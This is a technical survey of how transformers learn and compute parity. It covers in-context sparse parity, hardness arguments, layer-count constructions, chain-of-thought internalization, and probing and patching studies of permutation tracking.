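The proposal also predicts that a task vector should fail when one example can't determine the rule. Dong and colleagues confirmed such failures in language models, using one-to-one mappings that, in their theory, a single example can't capture. For y = 2x + 3, the average of (13, 29) and (86, 175) is (49.5, 102), which follows the rule but also fits "add 52.5". A model given only this pair might guess that y is about twice x. That would match the rough doubling in Llama-3-8B at layer 12, although nobody has tested whether the copied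 state there acts as a single example. One test would be to patch in states from two prompts with different combined examples. If each state acts as an example, the model should then recover the offset as well.

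## Parity over hidden bits: a rule that gives no partial credit

In hidden-subset parity, unlike in linear regression, a nearly correct rule predicts labels no better than random guessing. Each bit string in the prompt is labelled with the XOR (⊕) of the bits at certain positions, and the model has to infer those positions. If they are positions 1 and 3, the label of 110 is 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 and the label of 111 is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

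Researchers often fix the number of relevant bits and keep it small, which makes the task a sparse parity. There are 45 possible subsets when 2 of 10 bits are relevant, and 1,140 when 3 of 20 are. If any subset of the 20 bits can be relevant, there are more than a million.

### Why a nearly correct subset scores 50%

Suppose the label is x₁ ⊕ x₂, and a model has found only position 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Guess from x₁ alone | Correct? |
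|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The guess is right on two of the four inputs, which is no better than chance. The same holds for every wrong subset, because the guessed label differs from the true one exactly when the bits that are in only the guessed subset or only the true subset XOR to 1. For random strings, this happens half the time. Guessing positions 1, 2 and 3 therefore scores 50%, as does guessing positions 7 and 9.

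Knowing part of the subset shortens the search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one relevant bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. With 20 bits, that cuts the number of candidate subsets from 1,140 to 171. But accuracy stays at 50% until the whole subset is right, so it gives a learner no guidance before then.

Learning theorists make this precise with the statistical-query model, in which the learner never sees single examples. Instead it asks for averages over all strings, such as how often the label matches bit 4, and receives each answer with an error of up to τ. If +1 and −1 replace 0 and 1, XOR becomes multiplication, and a query asks for the average of the label times some function g(x) with values between −1 and 1. The argument then has three steps:

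1. The product of two different parities averages zero over random strings, so no parity is correlated with any other.
2. The squared correlations of g with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, and g can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them.
3. For every other subset, zero is an acceptable answer to the query. If the learner receives zero, it can rule out only those 1/τ² subsets.

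With τ = 0.01, one query rules out at most 10,000 subsets. About a hundred queries could be enough for 20 bits, but 100 bits have about 10³⁰ subsets and would need about 10²⁶ queries. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) cites the general results that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of bits n, or, for k relevant bits, as n to a power proportional to k.

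A gradient is also an average over examples, so researchers expect gradient-based methods to face a similar limit. For example, a linear-attention layer can carry out a single gradient step, which makes w proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢ. For a parity of two or more bits, every entry of that average is close to zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues used this estimator as a baseline. It scored 80.9% when the label was the majority value of a hidden set of bits, but 48.5% on two-bit parity.

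The limit applies to approximate averages, not to every use of gradients. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a version for finite samples and remarks that parity can become harder as the number of examples grows. Chance fluctuations in a small sample's averages contain information about the subset, but in a large sample the averages settle near zero. The paper also notes that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can in principle solve parity in polynomial time.

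### Elimination modulo 2

Single examples, used exactly, make the subset easy to find. Let sⱼ be 1 if position j counts and 0 if it doesn't. The examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 then give three equations modulo 2:

s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves s₃ = −1, which is 1 modulo 2. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset is {1, 3}.

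This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. *Online Gaussian elimination for quantum LDPC decoding* (2025) describes this form of it as arguably the simplest. Subtraction is XOR and the only nonzero multiplier is 1, so the method only needs to swap equations and XOR one into another. For random strings of n bits, about n + 2 examples are enough on average, and the number of operations grows only as n³.

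Each equation that doesn't follow from earlier ones halves the number of possible subsets. Three bits have eight subsets, counting the empty one. The first example leaves four, the second leaves {2} and {1, 3}, and the third leaves only {1, 3}.

Some queries can be answered with certainty before the subset is known. The string 101 is the XOR of 110 and 011, so its label must be the XOR of their labels, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The two subsets that fit these examples, {2} and {1, 3}, both give this answer.

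Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that transformers may be unable to carry out elimination in context because they process inputs in parallel, and elimination can't be done in parallel. Each round works on equations that the previous rounds changed. A model that handled one position per layer would need about 20 layers for 20 bits.

However, this argument covers only one procedure, and small sparse problems can also be solved in parallel. If 2 of 10 bits are relevant, feed-forward layers could compute the XOR of all 45 pairs for each example and compare each result with the label. Attention could then average these comparisons over the examples, and only the true pair would match every time. This would take only a few layers, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain a failure on this version of the task.

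### The 2023 test

Bhattamishra and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They trained GPT-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers from scratch, and drew a new subset and new random strings for every prompt. Each string entered the model as a single token, followed by its label. Each parity prompt had 140 strings. They scored the model's prediction for the last string and averaged the scores over 1,280 prompts.

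The problem sizes were chosen to separate gradient-like methods from methods like elimination. With n = 10 bits, of which k = 2 are relevant, the 140 examples exceed n^k = 100, so a gradient-like method has a reasonable chance. With 20 bits, of which 3 are relevant, n^k is 8,000, and the model would need something like elimination.

One baseline is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, trained on the same number of examples of a single rule. Another, nearest neighbour, uses the labels of the most similar earlier strings.

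| Task | Transformer | Feed-forward network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 bits, 2 relevant | 53.7% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Parity, 20 bits, 3 relevant | 49.1% | 50.2% | 55.3% |
| Parity, 20 bits, any subset | 50.6% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| AND of some bits or their negations, 28 bits | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |

The feed-forward network beats the transformer at parity only in the first row. With 20 bits it fails too, which is consistent with the query argument. Nearest neighbour does well on 10 bits without identifying which bits are relevant, because strings that agree on both relevant bits tend to be closer to each other. A method can therefore get partial credit by comparing whole strings, but that credit nearly disappears with 20 bits.

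Even the transformer's 53.7% may not reflect any use of the examples. If a string contains a single 1, only 9 of the 45 pairs include that position, so guessing 0 is right 80% of the time. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* that the best strategy for guessing without the examples scores about 55%.

During training on parity, the gradients of the transformer's weights fell almost to zero after a few iterations, which didn't happen for AND rules. Bhattamishra and colleagues didn't establish the cause. They found that models tended to do worse on families of rules whose members are uncorrelated, but low correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer scored 86.4% on a family of weighted-threshold rules whose average correlation was about as close to zero as that of two-bit parity.

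The same researchers then made the subset easy to find by giving the model a teaching sequence, which is a set of examples that only one rule in the family fits. For a sparse parity, the sequence contains one string per relevant position, with a 1 in that position and 0s everywhere else. If the subset is {1, 3}, the sequence is 100 → 1 and 001 → 1. These examples identify the subset only if exactly two positions are known to count, since {1, 2, 3} would also fit them.

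Transformers trained on prompts that began with such a sequence labelled all the later strings correctly. They can therefore take a subset from the prompt and compute the XOR of those bits in a new string. But the teaching strings make the subset almost explicit, so the model doesn't have to solve any equations. The strings are also no longer uniformly random, which is the case the hardness results cover.

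### Later tests: other architectures, mixed training and written steps

Park and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 10 bits, 2 of them relevant, in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a sequence in order and carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next. A two-layer Mamba solved the task, while transformers with up to 24 layers failed even after a million training steps. Hybrids of the two also succeeded. Replacing only the transformer's position encoding with an initial Mamba block let it learn the task almost as efficiently as Mamba.

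Park and colleagues suggest that sequential computation or the convolution in Mamba's first block helps. Sequential computation can't be enough by itself, because the LSTM in the 2023 test also reads its input in order and scored only 51.1%.

Kim and colleagues showed that a plain transformer can learn the task too. Their 12-layer model was still stuck after a million steps when they trained it on sparse parity alone. When they trained it on six tasks at once, including four kinds of regression, it passed 95% accuracy on two-bit parity after about 3,000 steps and on three-bit parity after about 5,000. Parity made up a smaller share of each training batch than before, so extra parity data can't explain the improvement.

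The earlier failures on 10 bits therefore came from training, because the architecture can represent a solution that training on parity alone didn't find. Kim and colleagues believe the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn from parity alone. In support of this, a model that had just begun to learn one task usually learned another much faster. First teaching models to retrieve matching items, as an induction head does, didn't help much, and the shared structure remains unidentified. These experiments used strings of 10 or 15 bits, so they don't show that transformers can learn elimination on larger problems.

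Another way to make parity learnable is to restore the partial credit. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write out the running XOR:

x_a, then x_a ⊕ x_b, then x_a ⊕ x_b ⊕ x_c, and so on,

where a, b and c are the relevant positions. The examples in the prompt contained these steps as well. The first written bit is simply a copy of the bit at position a, so it matches one position every time and the others only half the time. Each later step adds one unknown position. Instead of choosing among all subsets at once, the model chooses among d positions at each step, where d is the length of the string.

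Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that about d log d training tasks can be enough for a suitable learner, and their transformers came close to this. With 15 bits, training on about 122 subsets gave more than 95% accuracy on unseen subsets. This held for three to seven relevant positions, although seven positions allow 6,435 subsets. Without written steps, transformers trained only on parity stayed near chance however many subsets they saw. The choice of training tasks also mattered, since with 10 bits, a model never trained on subsets whose second relevant position was 5 scored 45.6% on them.

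Several papers from 2026 remove the written steps again, but for a different task. *Learning through Internalization* proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with written steps, then learn to answer directly as training removes them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* moves the intermediate parities for 16 relevant bits into the model's hidden states. Both keep one subset fixed throughout training, as do the sparse-parity tests in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. The model stores that subset in its weights and only has to compute the parity of its bits, so these results don't show how a model could infer a new subset from a prompt.

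### Hidden progress during training

The best-known evidence of gradual progress on parity also comes from tasks with a fixed subset. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained various networks on sparse parities. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time, then rose abruptly. On small problems, the rise came after roughly n^O(k) training steps.

Barak and colleagues' analysis suggests that training makes steady progress during the flat stretch, even though it looks like a random search that suddenly succeeds. The gradient is slightly different in size for weights on relevant positions than for weights on irrelevant ones, a difference they call a Fourier gap. Training gradually amplifies this difference, but the loss and accuracy barely change until the relevant weights dominate.

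This progress happens between checkpoints, not between layers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reuses the transformer from the 2022 work and describes it as having a single block, so the model's answer cannot form across successive layers.

Similar progress could happen across layers only if the layers did something like training on the examples in the prompt. Each layer might then amplify the relevant positions a little. But such training takes many steps even on small problems, and a transformer has only a few dozen layers.

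### What a middle layer could hold

The label is a single bit, so a model can't settle part of it early, as it might with the approximate size or last digit of a number. Any partial progress would have to be in identifying the subset of bits that determines the label, for example by tracking which subsets are still possible. After 110 → 1 and 011 → 1, the remaining subsets are {2} and {1, 3}.

Ordinary probes could easily miss such a state. The two remaining subsets disagree about every position, so a probe for whether position 1 counts would score 50%, even though the model had ruled out six of the eight subsets. The state does determine that exactly one of positions 1 and 2 counts, and exactly one of positions 2 and 3, so the probes would have to look for these combinations.

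The logit lens has a different problem. If any subset is allowed, the remaining candidates either all agree on the query's label or split exactly in half. For example, if {2} and {1, 3} remain, the query 101 must have label 0, while 100 is equally likely to have either label. An ideal learner's confidence in the answer therefore jumps from 50% to 100%, even if it narrows down the subsets gradually. In sparse parity, only subsets of k positions are allowed, so confidence can take intermediate values and rise gradually.

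No published study appears to have looked for this record layer by layer. Abedsoltan and colleagues came closest. They trained linear probes that identified the relevant position at each written step with 91% to 100% accuracy, but they probed only the final attention layer, and the written steps had already split the subset into single positions.

The nearest relative that researchers have examined across layers is a task with rules of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers to infer a and b from examples, and the models also succeeded with pairs (a, b) absent from training. They identified two methods:

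- Ratio matching finds an example whose inputs are a multiple of the query's. If (2, 3) gives z, then (4, 6) gives 2z.
- Modular regression combines several examples whose weighted inputs add up to the query, and adds their outputs with the same weights.

In a four-layer model, states in the third layer were similar for inputs with the same ratio y/x. With two examples in the prompt, the last layer distinguished only queries whose ratio matched that of an example. With more examples, it grouped queries by their answer, as modular regression would. A two-layer model used ratio matching throughout.

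Modulo 2, the only nonzero multiplier is 1, so ratio matching reduces to finding an identical string, and modular regression becomes the XOR of earlier examples and their labels. The four-layer result suggests how a transformer might label a string without explicitly representing the subset. But He and colleagues compared the model's internal states without changing them. A ratio is also a property of the query's inputs, so it helps the model find useful examples but doesn't determine the answer.

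Kim and colleagues' jointly trained transformers would allow a direct test, because they solve sparse parity in one pass without written steps. Researchers could probe each layer for single positions and for combinations such as s₁ ⊕ s₂, keeping the number of examples fixed because extra examples rule out subsets regardless of what the layers do. Some combinations should become readable several layers before others if the model works by elimination, whereas all should become readable at about the same depth if it checks all the pairs in parallel.

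## Parity of a bit string: how many layers it takes and what each one holds

When the relevant positions are fixed, a model only has to XOR the bits at those positions and doesn't have to infer the positions from examples. A transformer can compute this XOR in at least two ways, which produce different partial results in its middle layers.

### Counting and pairing

The counting route doesn't need more layers for longer strings. An attention head averages the bits by giving every position equal weight, and a later layer tests whether the number of 1s is odd. For 10110100, the average is 4/8, so the count is 4 and the parity is even.

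In the tree route, each layer XORs neighbouring results:

1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 0, 1, 0 → 1, 1 → 0

Every layer halves the number of results, so eight bits take three layers and 1,024 bits take ten. Probes on a model that follows one of these routes exactly should find the following:

| After layer | Counting route | Tree route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the count, 4 | the XOR of each pair: 1, 0, 1, 0 |
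| 2 | the answer, 0 | the XOR of each half: 1, 1 |
| 3 | the answer, 0 | the answer, 0 |

Under the counting route, a linear probe for parity can beat chance before the model has computed parity. Given only the count, the probe can do no more than apply a threshold to it. For random eight-bit strings, guessing "even" for counts up to 4 and "odd" for higher counts is right 64% of the time. For 30 bits, the best threshold is right 57% of the time. Under the tree route, a guess at parity based on the XOR of one half of the string is right 50% of the time, and the XORs of the two halves may be stored at different token positions.

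Strings with the same parity can distinguish the two routes, counting the 1s and taking the XOR of each pair of bits. Changing 10110100 to 10000100 lowers the count from 4 to 2 but leaves the XOR of each pair unchanged. Changing the original string to 10100101 instead keeps the count at 4 but makes the XOR of every pair 1.

With either route, the answer does not improve gradually, because a count that is off by one gives the wrong parity and the XOR of only some of the bits is no better than a guess.

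### Why attention finds parity hard

A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Parity's sensitivity is always n, the length of the string, while a majority vote's is zero unless the vote is nearly tied.

Attention makes parity hard to compute. If a head averages n bits, flipping one of them changes the average by only 1/n, for example from 0.500 to 0.501 in a string of 1,000 bits. The rest of the model has to turn that small difference into the opposite answer.

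Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position, cannot compute parity for strings of every length. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the bits, say 1%, so that nearly every head attends to them. In a long enough string, the output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length. Flipping any other free bit reverses the parity but leaves the output unchanged, so the model must make mistakes. The argument doesn't apply to tasks like checking that a string contains only 1s, because a head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and a single 0 is enough to determine the answer.

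For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn showed that changing one input symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, under assumptions about the smoothness of the model's functions. A model could still classify every string correctly, but on long strings its probabilities would be barely above or below one half. Both limits assume that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as strings get longer, so they do not apply to the tree route, whose depth grows.

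### A two-layer construction

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity at any length. It follows the counting route. They place a start token at position 0, so an eight-bit string occupies n = 9 positions. Position i carries the number i/n and a label for whether i is even or odd. If k is the number of 1s, the calculation for 10110100, where k = 4, goes as follows:

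1. The attention part of the first layer averages over all positions, which gives k/n = 4/9.
2. The feed-forward part of the first layer compares i/n with k/n at every position. It writes 1/n where i = k and 0 elsewhere, so it marks position 4, whatever bit is there.
3. In the second layer, two heads at the start token average these marks. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions.
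4. The difference between the two heads is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even. Position 4 is even, so the parity is 0.

The second step needs only three units, which together compute

(1/n) × [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]

At i = 4 the bracket is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, at i = 3 it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and at i = 2 it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Three units are enough at any length because the positions each test a different value of k in parallel. After the first layer, the start token holds the count but not the parity. The position of the mark determines the parity, and the second layer brings that information to the start token.

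Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction and found it perfectly accurate on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence falls as the strings get longer, as Hahn's result predicts. When n is even, the final score is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how unevenly the heads weight odd and even positions. With 99 bits and c = 1, the output probability differs from 0.5 by about 0.00004.

Layer normalisation can make this score arbitrarily large, but only if it omits the small constant that standard implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity in the usual way, the models failed to learn it.

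### Why one layer is not enough

Until 2026 it was unknown whether a single layer could do the same. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that it can't, which makes two the minimum. They consider one set of weights, with a fixed number of heads and a feed-forward part of fixed size, that has to work at every length. Their proof bounds the average sensitivity of anything such a model can compute:

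1. In a head's weighted average, each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and one of two fixed amounts to the denominator. If the last bit, which determines what the head looks for, is held constant, every entry of the head's output is one linear function of the bits divided by another.
2. The feed-forward part and the choice of output token apply a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons to these ratios. A classical theorem of logic reduces all of this to the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each of bounded degree.
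3. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, the sign of one such polynomial changes for only about √n of the n possible single-bit flips, averaged over all strings. A fixed number of polynomials therefore also gives about √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

Parity of an n-bit string has average sensitivity n, so every such model fails once strings are long enough. The bound on average sensitivity can't be lowered much, because one layer with one head can compute a majority vote, whose average sensitivity is about √n.

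The two-layer construction uses the number i/n at every position, which depends on the length of the whole string. In a language model, each position has access only to the tokens up to that point, so the length isn't available at most positions. Other constructions avoided this problem but needed hard attention, layer normalisation without its stabilising constant, or access to later tokens. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a construction with none of these requirements, but it uses four layers. They don't prove that four are necessary.

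Their first layer splits the string into a fixed, even number of interleaved strings and adds a single 1 to each. Because the number of strings is even, the added 1s don't change the overall parity, and each new string has at least one 1 but relatively few. The next three layers find the parity of all these strings in parallel. For each string, they compute a number that depends on the count of 1s, convert it into attention scores, and put almost all the attention on the position whose index equals the count. That position's label gives the parity. The final feed-forward part then XORs the few parities together.

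The highest attention score exceeds the others by a margin that grows at least as fast as n⁶, so the result stays close to +1 or −1 on long strings. The early layers store roughly 1/k, where k is the count, rather than k itself. A linear probe for k could therefore fit poorly even when the model is counting, and a probe for 1/k would do better.

### Learning parity from written steps

Training is a separate obstacle. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* examines how a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of k fixed but unknown positions by writing out intermediate XORs. These XORs form a tree, and the model produces each one by attending to two earlier tokens.

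Bits are again written as +1 and −1, so XOR is multiplication. The average of two bits is 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, so a fixed function that maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, turns the average into the product. The model only has to learn which two tokens to attend to.

The written steps make those tokens easy to find. If an intermediate result y is the product of bits a and b, then y × a × b equals 1 in every example, while for an unrelated pair the product averages close to zero. When attention starts uniform, the gradient contains these averages, so it is largest for the two correct tokens. With enough examples, and with the correct earlier results supplied, training finds them in one gradient step. The final label provides no such signal when k is greater than 2, because it isn't correlated with any single pair of input bits.

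Experiments on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits agreed with this. A model trained only on the final label learned to output a value near zero for every string, halfway between the two labels, and using several layers didn't help. Training with the correct intermediate XORs solved the task. A third model had to build on its own intermediate results during training. Its error on the intermediate steps fell considerably, but its answers never improved, because the last XOR is uninformative until all the earlier levels are right.

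*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a running XOR. It proves that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of k bits in a string of fixed length. But learning this parity without written steps takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with k, if training has limited memory and a fixed number of passes over the data. Written steps reduce this to a number that grows almost linearly with the length of the string.

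In tests on 100-bit strings, models that did not write out intermediate steps used up their allotted examples before learning the parity when four or more bits were relevant. With written steps, a model with one layer and one head learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and at each step it attended mainly to the next relevant bit.

Training repeatedly on the same examples can partly replace the steps. On 20-bit strings with six relevant bits, a four-layer model learned to answer directly when it saw 50,000 examples many times each, but failed when given a million examples. This fits the earlier remark that parity can become harder as the number of examples grows.

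### Moving the steps into layers

If the written steps form a tree, a deeper model could compute one level per layer and write nothing. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* trains a model to do this. With 16 relevant bits, the tree contains 15 XORs: eight at the lowest level, then four, two and one. Training has four stages:

1. The model sees all the intermediate XORs, and the first layer learns to compute the eight lowest ones.
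2. Blanks replace those eight, and the second layer learns the next four from the first layer's results.
3. Blanks replace those four as well, and the third layer learns the next two.
4. Blanks replace those two, and the fourth layer learns the answer.

Each stage removes half of the XORs that are still visible, so there are L = log₂ k stages and the same number of layers. Removing the XORs one at a time would take k − 1 stages. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that when k is a fixed fraction of the string's length, the halving method works with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with that length.

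The experiment used 30-bit strings and a four-layer model. The error jumped whenever blanks replaced a level of the tree, then quickly fell back to near zero. By the end, the model answered every validation string correctly in a single pass. Its attention maps showed each layer attending to the two correct inputs for every XOR at its level of the tree.

The model also stores results at the blanks. The final position receives its answer only in the fourth layer, after the model has completed 14 of the 15 XORs at other positions. Someone who probed only the final position would therefore see the answer appear all at once, and would have to probe the blanks to find the separate parts.

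However, the researchers built much of this layout into the model. Fixed gates let each layer write new results only at its own level of the tree, a mask prevented each result from using values at its own level or above, and a fixed function performed the XOR. Training had to find which two positions to combine. The attention maps show that it did, but not that an ordinary transformer would assign one level to each layer.

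### Absorbing the steps into one layer

*Learning through Internalization* proves that a single layer can also internalize the written steps. Its model uses linear attention, so it adds up the weighted bits instead of averaging them. It then applies a fixed zigzag function, which equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. With a weight of 1 on each relevant bit and 0 on the others, the sum is the number of relevant 1s, so the layer finds parity by counting. For 10110100 with all bits relevant, the sum is 4 and the function returns 0.

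In *Learning through Internalization*, the written steps are running XORs, and training removes them one at a time. By the time training removes a step, the model has already learned to compute it directly from the input, so it only has to find one more relevant bit. The steps become weights within the same layer, and no intermediate layer holds a partial parity.

One layer can compute parity under different assumptions from those in the proof that it can't. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, points out that one head is enough if the complexity of the feed-forward part can grow with the string's length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) lets the number of heads grow instead, and proves that a layer with no feed-forward part needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits.

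| Result for one layer | Input length | Attention | Feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: Kozachinskiy and colleagues | every length, same weights | softmax, fixed number of heads | fixed size |
| Possible: *Learning through Internalization* | fixed | linear, one head | zigzag with a corner at every whole number |
| Possible: Wen and colleagues | fixed | softmax, one head | width grows with k |
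| Possible: *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* | fixed | softmax, k heads | none |

The zigzag function accounts for most of the difference. A string of 1,000 bits can contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 ones, so the function needs about 1,000 corners. A standard feed-forward part with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit per corner, so no fixed size is enough for every length. Linear attention also helps, because flipping a bit changes the sum by 1 but the average by only 1/n. This matters less, since at a fixed length a model can undo the averaging by multiplying by n.

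Hsu gives a bound for the trade-off when a ratio of two polynomials replaces the feed-forward part. With h heads and polynomials of degree at most p, computing the parity of n bits requires h × p to be at least n/4. With ten heads and 1,000 bits, p must be at least 25.

A two-bit case shows how extra heads can do the work. Suppose c is the count, and the denominators of two heads are c + 1 and c + 2. Together the heads can produce

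13 + 36/(c + 1) − 96/(c + 2)

which equals 1, −1 and 1 for counts of 0, 1 and 2. The sign gives the parity. Each further bit adds another change of sign and requires another head. Chiang and Cholak's model avoids this growth because each position tests one possible count, and a second layer collects the result.

Given enough width, trained models don't have to compute the steps one layer at a time. *Learning through Internalization* tested more ordinary transformers on keeping a running total modulo some number, which is bit parity when that number is 2. Even some one-layer models learned to answer without written steps. For totals modulo 7 over 25 steps, adding width helped more than adding depth at the same parameter count, and 25-layer models did poorly. This counts against the idea that each written step moves into its own layer. It is weaker evidence against combining the steps in a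 tree, which would need only about five layers for 25 steps.

Many of the models that learned to answer directly did worse on inputs whose totals were unusual in training. For parity, deeper models were less affected. The researchers suggest that in a shallow model, a single feed-forward part has to handle many tokens at once and doesn't learn to do so reliably from random strings. Counting the 1s would produce this weakness. Fewer than one in a thousand random 25-bit strings have under five 1s or more than 20, so a model could learn how parity alternates across common counts and still fail on rare ones. A tree XORs only two bits at a time, and random strings contain every combination of two bits. Measuring accuracy separately for each count would help show which method a trained model uses.

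## Tracking permutations: parity first, the rest later

When a model tracks objects through a series of reorderings, the parity of the result is only part of the answer, not all of it as with a string of bits. Researchers can therefore check whether the model finds the parity before the rest.

The model reads a sequence of reorderings and, after each one, outputs the order that the objects are now in. A reordering such as 231 moves the first object to position 2, the second to position 3 and the third to position 1. Starting from ABC, three steps might go as follows:

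| Step | Reordering | Its parity | Resulting order | Parity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | odd | BAC | odd |
| 2 | 231 | even | CBA | odd |
| 3 | 132 | odd | CAB | even |

Two of the three steps are odd, so the final result is even, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as candidates. Reordering the steps could change the exact result but not the parity. For example, if the first two steps trade places, the result after step 2 is ACB instead of CBA, and both are odd.

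### Four ways to combine the steps

Li and colleagues used this task with three and with five objects, and compared trained models with four algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies one reordering per layer, from left to right, so 100 steps take about 100 layers.
- The parallel algorithm handles all the steps at once in a fixed number of layers. This is possible with three objects, because the model only has to track the parity of the swaps and a count of rotations modulo 3. With five objects, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.
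- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring results in every layer, as the tree route does for bits, so 100 steps take seven layers.
- The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity of every result in a few early layers, then works out the rest of the answer by the associative method. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for it.

The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to read the exact order and its parity. They also used a form of activation patching called prefix patching, in which the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in their first reordering. At one layer, they copied the clean states into the corrupted run for every position up to a chosen point. If this restores the clean answer, those positions hold everything about the first reordering that later layers use.

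With eight steps and the associative algorithm, restoring position 1 is enough before the first layer. After one layer, position 2 holds the combination of steps 1 and 2, so the researchers have to restore two positions. After two layers they have to restore four, and after three layers all eight. Each algorithm predicts a different pattern:

| Algorithm | Exact order readable | Parity readable | Positions to restore |
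|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | for one more step per layer | with the exact order, or never | one more per layer |
| Parallel | for all steps from a fixed layer | for all steps from a fixed layer | only the first, then all |
| Associative | for twice as many steps per layer | with the exact order, or never | twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | for twice as many steps per layer | for all steps from an early layer | depends on whether the two answers share a parity |

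A model that runs one of these algorithms should show its pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that the model runs it.

### Early parity in some models but not in others

For each number of objects, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 reorderings, kept a tenth for analysis and trained models on the rest. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 or different sizes of Pythia, and some models started from random weights.

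The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. In both groups, the maximum sequence length at which the exact order was readable grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm.

In the parity-associative models, parity became readable in the early or middle layers, well before the exact order did for long sequences. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the state held only the parity.

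In some associative models, the parity probe failed at every layer, and in others it succeeded only at the last. These models output the correct order, which determines the parity, so they must contain the parity information in some form. A linear probe can miss it if the odd and even orders alternate, like the corners of a hexagon coloured black and white in turn. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other five, but no line separates the black corners from the white ones.

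In the parity-associative models, the states for the six orders of three objects formed a triangular prism. The three odd orders formed one triangular face and the three even orders the other, so each edge between the faces joined an odd order to an even one. An order can therefore be identified by its parity and its edge. The pairing of odd and even orders varied between models. With five objects the arrangement was less regular, but the states still split by parity. Within each parity, they formed four clusters based on the first object's position, with two of the five possible positions sharing a cluster.

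### Patching pairs with the same or different parity

Probes can read parity from early layers of the parity-associative models. To test whether the models compute it separately, Li and colleagues divided the patching pairs by whether their clean and corrupted answers had the same parity.

In the associative models, the number of positions to restore grew exponentially with depth for both sets of pairs. Parity-associative models showed the same growth only when the parities matched. In that case, the corrupted run already had the correct parity, and the patch had to supply only the rest of the answer.

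When the parities differed, patching before the model had computed parity, at roughly layers 3–5, gave predictions with the clean parity. After those layers, the last position already held the parity of the corrupted sequence, and restoring earlier positions didn't change it. A later patch could still move the prediction towards the clean answer by supplying some of the remaining information, but the prediction had the wrong parity.

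In the same patched run, the answer's parity came from one sequence and other properties of the answer came from another. This result is much stronger evidence for separate parts than the order in which two probes succeed.

### Parity heads and errors on long sequences

The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd reorderings. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd reorderings than to even ones. In the three-object model, two heads in layer 1 scored 90% and 86%. In the five-object model, two heads in layer 3 scored 84% and 81%. No head in the associative models they examined scored above 6%.

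These parity heads are consistent with the counting route, with the model counting odd steps instead of 1s. Some attend mainly to the middle of the sequence and others to its later part, so several may contribute to one count. Their attention patterns don't show how the model turns the count into a parity.

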